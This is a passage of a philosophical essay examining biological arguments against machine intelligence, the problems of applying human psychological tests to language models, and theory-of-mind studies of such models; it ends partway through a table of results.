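1. An organism has to keep making itself, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive.
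2. A system without goals of its own is not an agent, and a system that is not an agent can't have general intelligence.
3. People supply an algorithm's goals, along with its data and the computer it runs on.
4. So today's kind of AI can't have general intelligence.

Engineers use the word "agent" more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A language model qualifies if software lets it use tools and see the results. Jaeger would say it still acts on behalf of whoever set the task.

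Step 2 is the weakest. It is partly true by definition, because Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as an ingredient of general intelligence. He doesn't show that a system needs its own goals to have the other ingredients. A court interpreter, for example, conveys what other people want to say, and has to understand them to do it well. Jaeger could reply that the interpreter chose the job, but that choice doesn't make the interpreting good.

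Goals and intelligence are also separable in nature. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, points out that bacteria and slime moulds pursued their own survival long before anything could think, and that intelligence doesn't by itself motivate anyone to do anything. Even Pezzulo and Levin (2026), who want engineers to learn much more from biology, say in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* that autonomy is a precondition for everything else in organisms but "not necessarily in artificial systems". An organism has to sustain itself to exist, but people can keep a computer running by supplying its electricity.

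Jaeger's other two differences between organisms and algorithms concern how each is built and what kind of world it operates in. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after they fold, a physical process that the genes don't specify. Jaeger infers that an algorithm can interact with the physical world only through sensors and motors that people designed for it, and that putting the algorithm in a robot doesn't change this.

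*Glamour muscles* (2023) agrees that a moving body is not enough, because the robot's designers have already decided what counts as an input and which actions the robot can take. But the paper argues that embodiment doesn't have to involve movement. It suggests that language models could have a linguistic equivalent if they help determine how people use language, instead of only following existing usage.

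It is hard to see why social cognition would depend on how a cell is built. People with cochlear implants hear through a microphone, a processor and electrodes that engineers designed, and they can still tell from a friend's voice that something is wrong. The implant is the kind of externally supplied interface that Jaeger describes. He could answer that the rest of the person is alive, but then the difference between people and machines would not lie in the interface.

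### Finding out what matters

Jaeger also says that algorithms operate in a "small world", a term from the statistician Leonard Savage. Every problem in a small world has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible steps between them, as in chess. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must first work out what the problem is.

Even a bacterium can pick out what is relevant to it, such as whether something is food or poison. Jaeger argues that an algorithm can't do this because it would face an infinite regress. To search for a solution, it must first limit the search to relevant facts. Finding those facts is itself a search, which needs its own limits, and so on.

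But the bacterium escapes the regress through natural selection, not by reasoning. It has receptors for certain chemicals because ancestors with such receptors survived, so evolution had already determined what was relevant. If a mechanism shaped by evolution can count as a solution, it is unclear why one shaped by training can't. Jaeger would reply that food matters to the bacterium itself, while nothing matters to an algorithm. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm would pick out the wrong facts.

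The idea of a small world also fits a language model's format better than its tasks. The model has a fixed set of tokens, but a user can type, "My brother hasn't spoken to me since the funeral. Should I ring him?" That question has no definite goal or list of permitted steps, and a sensible answer depends on working out what else one needs to know.

Jaeger made a testable prediction that algorithms can't compete with people where a situation calls for common sense or contains ambiguous information. He also wrote that a purely formal system has no double meanings. Language models now explain puns and ask users what they meant. They may do this less reliably than people, but on Jaeger's account they shouldn't be able to do it at all, except as mimicry. If mimicry includes doing this reliably across many situations, it is compatible with having the capacity in the sense used here.

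Jaeger does not object to silicon as such, because he writes that living and non-living matter differ in "organization rather than composition". A machine that made and maintained itself might meet his requirements for intelligence, whatever its material. He doubts that anyone will build one soon, and expects general intelligence, if people ever create it, to come from a biology laboratory.

### New uses for a screwdriver

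In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Jaeger and the biologist Stuart Kauffman made a related argument about affordances, the things an object lets a particular creature do. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

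Kauffman likes to ask people to list all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The list seems to have no end, and no rule seems to generate the next item. Kauffman and Roli (2021) conclude in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that set theory can't handle affordances, such as these uses, and that therefore nobody can deduce how living things will evolve. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman apply the idea to AI. They argue that an algorithm works with possibilities its formal set-up already contains, so it can't discover a new use for an object, whereas organisms do this all the time.

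*Emergence of Organisms* illustrates the idea with a robot that sweeps floors. The floor happens to have bumps near the sockets where the robot recharges. The robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that fits the bumps exactly, which helps it reach the sockets faster. Nobody designed the dent as a tool, and no list of the robot's parts would have included it.

The robot benefits from the dent by luck. To use the dent on purpose, it would have to detect contact with a bump and learn that a socket is usually nearby. This is difficult if none of its sensors respond to the contact, but an animal without the relevant sense would have the same difficulty. If a sensor does respond, the robot has an ordinary learning problem. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a system that would learn new uses of objects by associating its actions with what it perceives, but does not demonstrate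 it.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms work out what is relevant from their goals, actions and affordances. Even if this is right, an algorithm that captured it incompletely might still find as many new uses for a screwdriver as most people do. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, but finding a new one doesn't require a complete list. People and language models constantly produce new English sentences, though nobody can list all of those either.

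### Social understanding and slow speech

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence connects intelligence with bodies for a different reason. In *Living Together* (2017), he argues that people became good at understanding one another because they can communicate so little of what they think. He measures this limit with an "embodiment factor", computing power divided by the rate of communication.

| | Desktop computer | Person |
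|---|---|---|
| Computing (operations per second) | about 10<sup>10</sup> | about 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Communication (bits per second) | about 10<sup>9</sup> | about 100 |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about 10<sup>16</sup> |

The figure for the brain is the least certain, since it estimates what a full simulation would need rather than what the brain itself does. With Moravec's much lower estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> operations, the person's factor would still be 10<sup>12</sup>. In more recent slides, Lawrence (2026) puts people at about 2,000 bits a minute and machines at 600 billion.

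People can't send each other their data as computers can, so each person has to keep a model of what the other knows, wants and feels, and use the few available words to correct it. Lawrence gives an example from the playwright Beau Willimon. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, and he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears, because she realizes that he knows. The sound conveys almost no information, but it is enough because each of them already has a detailed model of the other.

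If social intelligence arose because our communication is limited, a machine that can share everything has no need to develop it. Lawrence has suggested that we might be unable to reproduce our emotional intelligence without also reproducing that limit.

The limit could have shaped social understanding over evolution or childhood, but it doesn't produce the capacity from one moment to the next. After a stroke, the journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could communicate only by blinking one eyelid. He dictated a book that way, at a rate of 6 bits a minute according to Lawrence's slides. Nobody would expect his understanding of other people to have grown 300 times better as a result.

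Large language models complicate the argument because they learn from text written by people, who can communicate only slowly. Writers leave out what they expect readers to infer. An account of the scene with the kettle may never mention that the man knows about the mother, but a model will predict the tears better if it represents what each character knows. Training on human text therefore rewards some of the same modelling that people had to develop because communication is slow. It also rewards shortcuts, such as learning that characters in sad stories often cry, so the argument gives a reason to expect some social cognition but can't show how much a model has.

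Lawrence has come to a similar view. In the slides for *The Atomic Human* (2024), he calls language models "human-analogue machines" and notes that large-scale access to human culture reduces ambiguity for them.

Language models also communicate little information to people relative to how much they compute. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits. That is over ten billion operations per bit, about a billion times the factor for Lawrence's desktop computer but well below the human one. The comparison is rough, and developers can copy a model's internal states directly, which nobody can do with a person's.

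Lawrence's argument is stronger for machines that learn without human data. If engineers trained a group of robots from scratch and let them share all their internal states, the robots might never learn to infer those states. Engineers could test this by training a second group that can exchange only a few bits at a time and comparing the two.

### Having something to lose

Jaeger takes another idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an organism has to work constantly to avoid dying. An algorithm doesn't have to, since anyone can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will perform as well as before. Jaeger concludes that "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". John Haugeland had similarly complained decades earlier that computers don't give a damn.

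This could be the most serious of the biological arguments against ascribing wisdom to machines. Good judgement means giving the right weight to what matters, and one might think that only a being to whom things matter can do that. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes reckoning, which computers do very well, from judgement, which requires commitment to the world and responsibility for getting it right. For example, a person who gives a friend bad advice to leave a marriage may lose the friend, while a chatbot that gives the same advice loses nothing.

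But having more to lose doesn't generally make people wiser, and being able to die doesn't make bacteria wise. Courts remove judges who have a personal interest in a case because it is likely to distort their judgement. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to think about a partner's infidelity. Participants reasoned more wisely when the unfaithful partner was a friend's than when it was their own. If good judgement came from having personal stakes, they should have reasoned more wisely about their own partner.

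A defender could more plausibly say that the adviser needs to care about the outcome, even if their own life isn't at risk. Pezzulo and Levin describe how far such concern can extend. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilize food prices in the next century, long after their own death. People also sometimes sacrifice themselves for a commitment. But if the requirement is concern for other people's good, it no longer follows from the need to keep oneself alive, which is where the argument from biology starts.

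Having something at stake could also matter because people learn from it. Somebody who has lost a parent knows things about grief that are hard to learn in other ways. A language model has been trained on what thousands of bereaved people wrote, which may or may not be an adequate substitute. We could find out by comparing its judgements about grief with theirs. Finally, we may trust advisers more when they have something to lose, because they have a reason to be careful. That is a good reason to hold the company behind a chatbot responsible for its advice, but it concerns an adviser's incentives rather than their ability.

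### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, a view he calls biological naturalism. In his account, brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating the body's internal condition, and emotions and a basic sense of self grow out of that regulation. A computer has no such condition to regulate, so on this view making it more intelligent would not make it conscious.

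This claim is about experience, not ability. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) also traces consciousness to metabolism, but leaves open the possibility that people could create it artificially. Either view could rule out social cognition or wisdom in machines only if these capacities require consciousness.

Seth himself co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) with thirteen others, including Legg and Hutter. The paper calls consciousness and intelligence "in principle orthogonal", meaning that a system could have either without the other. It also finds that many proposed signs of consciousness closely overlap with features that general intelligence needs. On some theories, this overlap makes more capable machines better candidates for consciousness, but it doesn't mean that a machine without consciousness must lack ability.

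The extra premise would also expose biological naturalism to a new kind of test. If only living things can be conscious and only conscious things can understand other people, then no machine can understand people. A single machine that reliably did so would show that one of these claims is false, but not which one, because there is no agreed way to check whether the machine is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues' estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions they use.

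### Machines that maintain or copy themselves

If self-production turns out to matter, engineers could try to build it. Pezzulo and Levin describe what those engineers would have to match. Tadpoles grown with eyes on their tails could still learn from what they saw, even though the eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain. Flatworms whose heads dissolved in a barium solution grew new heads that could tolerate barium. Both animals coped with a problem their ancestors had probably never met.

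Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as reaching a goal by varied means, so they count some AI systems as intelligent. But they think machines still rely heavily on outsiders, and they compare what engineers have built with what organisms do.

| In organisms | Closest artificial equivalents | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Programs that choose their own training examples or learn by playing themselves | Most learning is still passive, and none of it serves the system's own upkeep |
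| Self-assembly from active parts | Modular robots that put themselves together | Outsiders make the parts and decide what each is for |
| Continual rebuilding | Models that keep learning new tasks | Outsiders usually fix the design and the measure of success |

Their paper proposes a research programme and does not report a working machine. Hintze (2026) went further with reproduction in a November 2026 experiment, *Self-Replicating Language Models*, which built small language models that produce offspring. Each model writes out a "genome", a program of 1,791 bytes in the simplest version. A surrounding software environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs this program to train a new model to write out the same genome. The new model sometimes makes mistakes, which serve as mutations.

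Hintze followed one line for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each parent. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in the others was fatal, because almost any change breaks a program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the genome. A harmless mutation appeared in one of the comments, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. So the models can reproduce and inherit changes, which evolution requires.

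The populations evolved much less well when Hintze used the weights themselves as the genome. Their average score in a simple game of catching blocks rose from 50% to only 57% to 60%, and many populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. In twelve populations, a change arose independently that turned the mutation code into a comment, so it no longer ran. Their members then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

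Hintze thinks large language models are close to being autopoietic, because they already write code and training data for other language models. Rosen's distinction suggests they are further away. Every organism needs materials from outside, as Hintze rightly says, but a cell makes the enzymes that convert them. In the experiment, the box runs the program, trains the models and prompts each one to reproduce. These are efficient causes, and the models don't make them. Nor do the models repair themselves or obtain their own electricity. Hintze's comparison of them to viruses, which also depend on a host's machinery, seems about right.

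The experiment also bears on whether intelligence grows out of life-like organization. The models that reproduced most easily could do almost nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote their first genomes, is far more capable but doesn't reproduce or maintain itself. Hintze also tried to get a real language model with 0.6 billion weights to pass its knowledge to a child model. After about two days of computing, the child could copy the genome almost perfectly, but on tests of knowledge and skill it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger than that parent.

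So far, software has developed general ability without producing itself, while programs that copy themselves have not become very capable. Jaeger could reply that the capable models acquired their ability from living people, but children get much of theirs that way too.

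## When a test made for humans shows a capacity in a machine

A language model that passes a psychologist's test of social understanding has answered as a socially capable person would. It may or may not respond as that person would to a grieving friend or a touchy colleague. Psychologists learned by studying people that those who score well are usually socially capable in other situations too. Anyone who assumes the same of a machine is extrapolating from people to a different kind of system.

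### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists routinely give chemicals to rats because they can't give them to people, and then have to decide what the rats' tumours imply about humans. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of this problem of extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

The easiest policy, assuming that a result carries over unless someone knows of a relevant difference, makes the inference look safer to people who know little about either species, because they know of few differences. A stricter policy is to demand proof that the chemical acts through the same mechanism in people. But anyone who knew that much would already know whether it causes cancer in people, and wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Both policies are common in arguments about machines, where some people take a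 passed test at face value and others want proof that the machine works as we do before they will count the test.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two systems are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on stored food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice, so they needed to know which animal people resemble. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice neutralize the poison very effectively, while rats and people don't. The poison that remains binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers found both in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They could conclude that the rat was the better guide without giving anyone the poison or knowing every step in the human body.

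To apply the method to a person and a language model, suppose both are given a story in which a meeting moves to another room after Priya has left the office, and are asked where Priya will go. To answer such questions reliably, a reader has to take in the events, work out which of them Priya knows about, keep her outdated belief separate from the facts, and use that belief to predict what she will do. The person sees the words and the model receives a list of tokens, but this difference matters only if it loses information that the later stages need. The comparison should focus on the stage that separates Priya's belief from the facts, because a system without it would answer incorrectly whenever the two differ.

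In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and find that language models differ from people at every one. Not all of these differences would change a result. For example, they say a model given the transcript of a conversation may miss anger that a human would hear in the speaker's voice. But a person reading the same transcript can't hear the voice either, so the difference lies in the evidence each received. Their most serious claim is that a model only moves from one likely token to the next and has no representation of the world. That describes how the software picks tokens, but it doesn't settle what the network computes to make some tokens likelier than others, which is the stage that matters for Priya.

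Steel's toxicologists could open up the rats but not the people they wanted to draw conclusions about. Researchers who study language models can record and change everything inside the machine they want to draw conclusions about, but they can't do this to the people they compare it with, and nobody has a detailed account of how a brain keeps track of what someone else believes. They therefore often know too little about the human mechanism to complete the comparison, and have to rely on behaviour more than Steel's method ideally would.

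### The argument from analogy

We have a similar problem with one another, since nobody observes another person's thoughts directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes John Stuart Mill's 1865 answer, known as the argument from analogy. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know that my feelings depend on my body. They also behave in the ways my feelings cause me to behave. So they probably have feelings too.

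Critics objected that Mill's argument that other people have minds generalizes from a single case, his own, and that nobody could check the conclusion. The philosopher Alec Hyslop defended the argument but thought it should assume that similar causes have similar effects, rather than that similar behaviour has similar causes, since another person's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. If states of my brain cause my thoughts, similar states of your brain probably cause thoughts in you.

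This version of the argument works very well for a sister, fairly well for a chimpanzee and less well for an octopus. It hardly works for a language model, because a data centre has no physical states much like those of a brain. The only similarity left is in behaviour, which developers trained the model to produce. The argument therefore gives no evidence either way about whether the model has a mind.

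Many philosophers now say that we believe in other minds because they best explain what other people do. This reasoning can extend to creatures unlike us, but it depends on how good the rival explanations are. Robert Pargetter, who defended it, mentioned the rival hypothesis that God works other people like puppets, which nobody takes seriously. For a language model, the rivals include the possibility that the test question was in its training data, as sometimes happens.

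Social cognition is easier to check than feelings are, at least if it is something a system can reliably do. We can find out whether someone's predictions about a colleague come true, even though we can't observe their pain as they do. Further testing can therefore provide much of the justification for ascribing such a capacity that the argument from analogy was supposed to provide.

### What equal scores mean

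For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing language models. Only 53% of the articles that introduced the benchmarks offered any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

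A test can also be valid for one group and misleading for another. Suppose a test of social understanding has twenty questions, ten adapted from well-known textbooks and ten newly written. A person who has never read those textbooks and a machine trained on them both take the test.

| | Textbook questions (10) | New questions (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Machine | 10 | 6 | 16 |

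The person and the machine both scored 16 out of 20, but the best guess is that the person will get 80% of new situations right and the machine 60%. We would expect a person who got only 60% right to score 12 on this test.

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance when this doesn't happen. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition:

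F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is how much of the capacity the test-taker really has, g is the group they belong to, and F gives the probabilities of the possible scores. The condition holds if, once we know how much of the capacity a test-taker has, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score. The invented test fails this condition because a person with 60% capacity would score 12 and a machine with the same capacity would score 16.

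Personality questionnaires written for humans can give misleading results for language models. People who agree with statements like "I worry about things" tend to disagree with statements like "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a correlation of −0.82 between scores on the two kinds of statement in almost 21,000 people. Across 56 language models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same answer to every statement. The ten commercial models were generally less biased than the others.

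A model that answers 5 out of 5 to every statement on a personality test can appear to have an ordinary personality. If half the statements are reverse-scored, it gets 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages are often close to that. Tests of social cognition are less vulnerable because they usually have right answers, but a model that tends to choose option B would still gain an advantage on a multiple-choice test where B is right too often.

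Researchers can also check whether a test agrees more with other tests of the same thing than with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for one ability, such as reasoning, often agreed with each other on how the models ranked no more than they agreed with benchmarks for a different ability, such as knowledge. One benchmark of social bias agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. If a test of social understanding ranks models just as a mathematics test does, it may be measuring some general skill. But the matching rankings can't prove that, because two separate abilities may improve together as developers build better models.

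Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They want researchers to stop using human tests on machines and build new ones. That seems right for personality, but too strict for abilities. Whether a machine correctly predicts where Priya will go doesn't depend on whom the question was written for. Researchers do need new evidence to generalize from these questions to other situations, and they can gather it by testing machines in those situations.

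### Crediting too much and too little

People can mistakenly credit a machine with a capacity because it sounds like someone who has it, or deny it a capacity because it failed for an incidental reason or succeeded in an unfamiliar way. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that the primatologist Frans de Waal calls the second mistake "anthropodenial" when people make it about animals. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers often warn that a model may pass a test without having the capacity, but hardly ever that it may have the capacity and still fail.

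In long sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb ("are") has to agree with a distant noun ("keys"). In one study, people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

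A dispute about analogies was harder to settle. In a typical puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Models did as well as people on such puzzles, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was shuffled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool such as a program they could run. People can look back at the printed alphabet and count with a finger.

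Webb's explanation is plausible, but it needs to be tested, for instance by giving the models a counting tool and seeing whether the gap closes. Otherwise a defender could excuse any failure by naming an extra demand in the task. An extra demand also doesn't excuse failure if it comes up in nearly every situation. For example, someone who understands other people only when the options are labelled A to D doesn't have much social cognition.

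People also deny that a machine has a capacity because it exercises that capacity differently from humans. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and their main example is addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them by rotation, using trigonometry, which is not how children learn to add. It got sums right that it had never seen, so it would be odd to say that it couldn't really add them.

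### Echoes of other people's intelligence

Some ways of producing the right answers seem to disqualify a machine from counting as intelligent. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, their machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each further reply from the user, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine could pass any hour-long conversation test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

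Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but the brilliance is theirs. But Block says that a machine people had equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as our intelligence is our own although our parents did so much to produce it. He also thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours.

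If a capacity is whatever a system can reliably do, Block's machine has the capacity to hold an hour's conversation. Block would take this as a reason to reject the definition. In practice his view and the definition rarely conflict, because nobody could build the machine. By his rough estimate it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, though his argument requires only that it be logically possible. Any lookup machine that people could build would have gaps, and enough new questions would expose them. Knowing how a real machine works is therefore useful mainly for predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

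*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that language models don't always work by lookup. In one experiment it describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they retrained it with a quarter of the tree of possible games missing and tested it on games from the whole tree, its moves were legal 99.98% of the time, about as often as before. In another experiment, researchers gave a language model the numerical codes and names of sixty colours, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they shuffled the names randomly.

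These results make it unlikely that such models only repeat stored answers, but a model can still repeat them on a particular test. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Nanda's network first memorized its training examples, then learned the general method, and finally removed the memorized part.

Memorization is a particular danger with famous tests. Bean and colleagues found that more than two in five benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that the questions were in the training data. A machine that had seen the questions before might still have the capacity being tested, but its score would no longer be good evidence of it.

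A machine can also answer new questions correctly by relying on the wrong thing. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts was satisfied. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answer, and Hans failed. The horse had been reading small changes in the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this beside an image classifier that recognized horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. (Hans was bad at arithmetic but remarkably good at watching people, so the experts had found a real ability and misidentified it.)

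A language model's social judgements come from text written by people. Children also learn from others when to apologize and what a sulk means, and we say that a child has learned tact once she can handle situations her mother never discussed with her. By that standard, a model that deals well with new situations has the capacity itself, rather than just repeating what people wrote.

Comparing machines with children doesn't make tests designed for children suitable for machines. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while developers train large models on trillions. That training text usually includes research on child psychology, which few children have read. Children also learn from what happens when they say the wrong thing to a friend, whereas a model in its first stage of training learns mostly from other people's descriptions of such moments. Its answers may therefore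 reflect what people write about social life more closely than what actually happens in it.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A model that passes a test of social understanding may be recalling the answer, following a cue in the wording, or using a general method of working out what people know and want. Pezzulo and Levin recommend borrowing controls from research on animals and infants, including trying to mislead the subject and studying its mistakes closely. Several kinds of experiment could distinguish between the three explanations.

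A model that recalls answers should fail on questions unlike anything in its training data, and one that follows cues should fail when the cues are missing or point the wrong way. The Othello experiment tested this with a board game, and researchers have also tested it with social questions. Success on one new set of questions shows that the model can go that far beyond its training, but not how much further it can go. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't be sure a question is new.

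In the early 1990s, psychologists gave children stories about outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. In a photograph story, someone photographs a cat on a chair, the cat moves to the bed, and the child has to say where the cat is in the photograph. Many autistic children got this right but failed the matching question about a person's belief, which suggested that their difficulty was not with outdated information in general. If a language model passed both versions, it could probably keep track of any kind of outdated information, and it would not need a special mechanism for reasoning about minds to pass. Passing only the belief version would be suspicious, because stories about mistaken people are much more common in its training text than puzzles about old photographs.

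Researchers can look for the part of a network that represents what a character in a story believes, and then change it. Finding that part isn't enough, because a network may make little use of information it contains, as Millière and Rathkopf warn. In the Othello experiment, Li's team altered the network's internal record of the board, and the network then tended to choose moves that were legal on the altered board. If changing one component altered a model's predictions about people in many different stories but left its other reasoning intact, that would be good evidence that the model uses a general method. If each type of story depended on a different component, the model would look more like a collection of tricks.

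A finding about one model may not hold for another, which is the extrapolation problem again. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracks a very simple component that attends to the preceding token. It compares nine existing versions of each of four small models, with each version trained from different random starting weights. The component appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but its position in the network varied more. Mechanisms for social reasoning are likely to be much harder to match across models.

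Developers could remove all discussion of people's thoughts and feelings from the training text. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with material on dangerous biology, and the resulting models knew much less about it. Social content is far harder to remove because almost everything people write involves people, and no well-known experiment has done it on a large scale. If a model trained this way could still predict what people would do, it would have to be using general reasoning. If it couldn't, that would show only that it needs to learn from examples of social life, as children presumably do. A more practical version would remove only the psychological tests and everything written about them. If a model trained without that material failed the tests, models that had passed them were probably relying on memory.

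**Social skills without human data.** In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents by having them play hide-and-seek millions of times. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The agents saw no human examples, so they can't have copied this adjustment to opponents from people. But they may have learned only which moves win in that game, without representing what an opponent knows. If agents trained this way could predict what unfamiliar partners would do in games they had never played, it would be hard to call their skill a copy of human intelligence.

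## Social cognition in artificial systems

It can be hard to tell whether a young child understands other people, just as it is with the agents that played hide-and-seek. A toddler who hands a toy to the right person may understand what that person wants, or may only have learned what earns a smile. In the 1980s psychologists devised a test of whether a child can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most research on theory of mind in machines has used some version of this test.

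### The false-belief test

John puts his cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home. Where will he look for the cat?

John will look in the basket, because he last saw the cat there and nobody has told him that Mark moved it to the box. As in the story about Priya's meeting, the right answer depends on keeping an outdated belief separate from the facts. Younger children often answer "the box". The test works only if the belief is false. If Mark had not moved the cat, a child who thought about John's belief and a child who just reported where the cat was would both say "the basket". Experimenters usually also ask where the cat really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

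Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the test in 1983, and the best-known version, from 1985, is about two girls, Sally and Anne. Children generally start to pass between the ages of four and six. In another version, the child learns that a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn and must say what Sam, who has only read the label, thinks is inside. Researchers can make either version harder by adding a layer of belief, for instance by asking where Mark thinks John will look.

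### The popcorn bag

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave such stories to language models and concluded that the best of them did about as well as nine-year-olds. For the version he published in 2024, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorized them. A model got credit for a task only if it also passed control versions in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski thought that either theory of mind had emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language, or the standard tests don't measure it even in people.

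*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it, such as criticizing a cake to the person who baked it. GPT-4 apparently could draw the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, seemed to beat people on that test, but further variations suggested that it merely tended to answer that characters didn't know things, which happened to suit the questions. Its higher score therefore lacked construct validity, because it didn't reflect a better understanding of faux pas.

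In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) had already responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper by changing small details of the stories. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, assigned to the word "chocolate" after "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
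|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

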